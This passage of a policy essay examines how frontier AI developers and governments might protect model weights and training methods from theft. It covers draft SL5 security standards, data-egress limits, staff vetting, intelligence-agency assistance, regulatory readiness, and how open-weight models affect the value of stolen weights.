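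Inside an enclave, only approved, digitally signed code may run, and researchers can't write and test code interactively. They can experiment more freely on the wider isolated network, where AI models may also run experiments, but the weights stay in the enclave.

The limit on outgoing data, for example, could restrict how a developer serves and trains its models. For a thief to need a full year to copy out two terabytes of weights, the limit has to be about 63 kilobytes per second. At roughly four bytes per token, that allows about 16,000 tokens of output per second, which might be enough for a research team but not for a service with millions of users. Training one model at two sites would be harder still. Sending one terabyte of updates a day would require about 180 times the permitted rate, so staff would have to carry encrypted drives between buildings. Thiergart and colleagues mention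 daily exchanges of this kind as a speculative possibility and admit that such training may be infeasible.

Customers couldn't use a model on this network either, since the network has no outside connections. The draft is mainly for a developer whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. Such a developer might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it would lose less revenue from isolation than a chatbot company would today.

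Thiergart and colleagues want frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Six months would be enough only if the buildings, chips and vetted staff were already in place. Their draft gives no separate timetable for each of these, but the chips may be the hardest to speed up, because their security features take years to develop and must be included before the design goes to the factory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes the project, warns that on the present path AI may automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

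A developer has little commercial reason to pay now for protection it may need in 2029, especially if its rivals don't. A mandate could require developers to prepare for SL5 without making them switch to it immediately. But Congress would be requiring expensive buildings and chips based on a draft whose contributors haven't settled how well some of the main measures would work.

The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its secure rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Hospitals and defence contractors often judged themselves much too favourably, which suggests that it doesn't.

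### Help that only a government can give

Neither a company's pledge nor a mandate imposed on it requires intelligence agencies to act, even though some of the missing protection depends on information and powers that only governments have.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that American intelligence agencies investigate foreign plans to steal, alter or sabotage AI systems, then send developers regular reports and urgent warnings. Much of this information would be classified, so the government would have to give security clearances to more people at the companies. A law that requires "adequate" security, as the EU's does, wouldn't provide these warnings.

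Vetting staff is another problem. Under the SL5 draft, employees fill in a private version of the long form used for US government clearances. For the most sensitive jobs, interviewers also question the employees and their references. But the company may use only records that a private employer can lawfully see, which might not reveal a secret relationship with a foreign agency. State laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts, information-sharing agreements or new legislation as possible solutions. Nevo cites federal rules for nuclear power as a precedent for special screening.

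Governments can also stage more realistic attacks. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to test important AI systems every three months, using break-ins, deception and software flaws that the makers don't know about. Commercial testers can't reproduce all of these methods. Mitch and colleagues note that government testers already offer free services to defence contractors, so Nevo's proposal would extend an existing practice. But the agencies may hold back their best techniques, because each test could reveal the techniques used to outsiders.

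The most expensive proposal is a government-owned data centre built to SL5, which Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would first build small pilots that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, a pilot could also house a model that was found to be dangerous only after it had been trained. Nevo argues that preparing these defences wouldn't in itself slow AI development, since the government could decide later whether to require anyone to use them.

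Congress could combine help from intelligence agencies with a mandate, or offer it to developers that volunteer to meet a standard. Offering it to volunteers would give companies a reason to opt in that doesn't depend on winning a government contract. But the agencies' help wouldn't guarantee security. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA.

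### Whether any standard is ready to become law

Legislators already have good material for the levels up to SL3, where RAND's experts disagreed only about details. RAND's SL3 list also includes the NIST requirements that defence contractors have had to meet since 2017, so inspectors and companies have years of experience with them. A legal minimum near SL3 might still be expensive.

Controls designed for AI are less settled. NIST's draft could eventually fill some of the gaps, but it is voluntary and preliminary, and NIST accepted comments on it until 25 September 2026. It covers access to the computers, their management, and data processing and storage. It leaves the site, building, supply chain and personnel to a related project, so a data centre could follow all its advice and still be vulnerable to a bribed technician. Wiley Rein's lawyers point out that NIST's publications often end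 up in contracts and regulations, so companies may have to follow this one even if Congress does not act.

SL4 is harder to turn into law because the experts disagreed about whether some of its most expensive controls would work. A regulator could require a result instead of those controls. One example from Mitch and colleagues is preventing sophisticated state attackers from accessing, copying out or tampering with model weights. Such a rule would let engineers choose their methods, but an inspector would still have to decide whether those methods would succeed. Test attacks by government teams would provide some evidence, though a more patient attacker could still steal the weights of a developer that passed.

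Waiting for a perfect standard also has drawbacks. The first binding electricity standards were poor, but they gave regulators the information and authority to improve them, and TSA replaced its unsuitable pipeline rules after a year. A regulator could correct a bad rule about logins or staff training just as quickly, but rules about buildings or chips need more testing before they become law, because a bad one is much harder to correct once a company has spent billions complying with it.

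As of late 2026, nobody could sensibly mandate full compliance with SL5. The published draft is version 0.1, its contributors expect to revise it heavily, and no developer could meet it with the chips then on sale. A law could still require developers to write a plan for reaching SL5, or to discuss security features with chip designers early enough to influence the next generation of chips.

### What stolen weights are worth

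Anyone can download an open-weight model, and in late 2026 the best of these trailed the best closed models by months. This limits the value of a stolen model. If the gap is six months, a thief who copies a closed model on its release day gets a lead of about six months over someone who waits for an open-weight equivalent, and the lead shrinks to about two months if the theft takes place four months after release.

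Security is therefore useful even if it only delays a thief. A six-month delay protects most of the model's value. The EU's Code of Practice already exempts models once open models have overtaken them, but a law that covers every model trained with more than 10^26 operations could keep requiring protection for old models after the reason for it has gone.

Open models also reduce the harm that a theft does to outsiders. If they reduced it by nine tenths in the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, the best security spending for society would fall from about $306 million to about $128 million. This is still more than the $90 million the developer would choose, so there is still an argument for a mandate, but for a much cheaper one.

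Six months may matter far more than this suggests. A criminal who steals a model that is unusually good at hacking could do great damage in a week, before defenders have anything comparable. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a rival could use a stolen model to build better ones, and the rival's advantage might grow instead of shrinking. Companies may also stop publishing the weights of their best models. A state that gains lasting access to a developer's network could steal every new model as it appears, so a six-month gap wouldn't make years of preparation pointless.

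Even perfect protection of the weights would leave the ideas behind them exposed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole eight months' worth of these improvements could train an equally good model with roughly half the computing power. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in a casual conversation. People at the researchers' workshop gave the attention mechanism behind modern language models as an example. No limit on outgoing data would stop someone from describing it over the phone.

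Few criminals have the chips to use a stolen training method, so protecting weights does more to keep frontier models from criminals than to keep a powerful state from catching up. Protecting weights also helps protect training methods, because someone who steals the weights can learn about some of the methods used to make them.

A developer that thought attackers were more likely to go after its weights than its ideas could reasonably protect the weights to SL4 and the ideas only to the equivalent of SL2. Protecting ideas more strongly would affect researchers' daily lives. At the highest level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, researchers would work on the most sensitive ideas only at approved sites, accept restrictions on travel and perhaps live on the premises. Experts generally didn't dispute that strong security was needed or that such measures would be disruptive, but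 they disagreed about whether a company's ideas were worth so much disruption.
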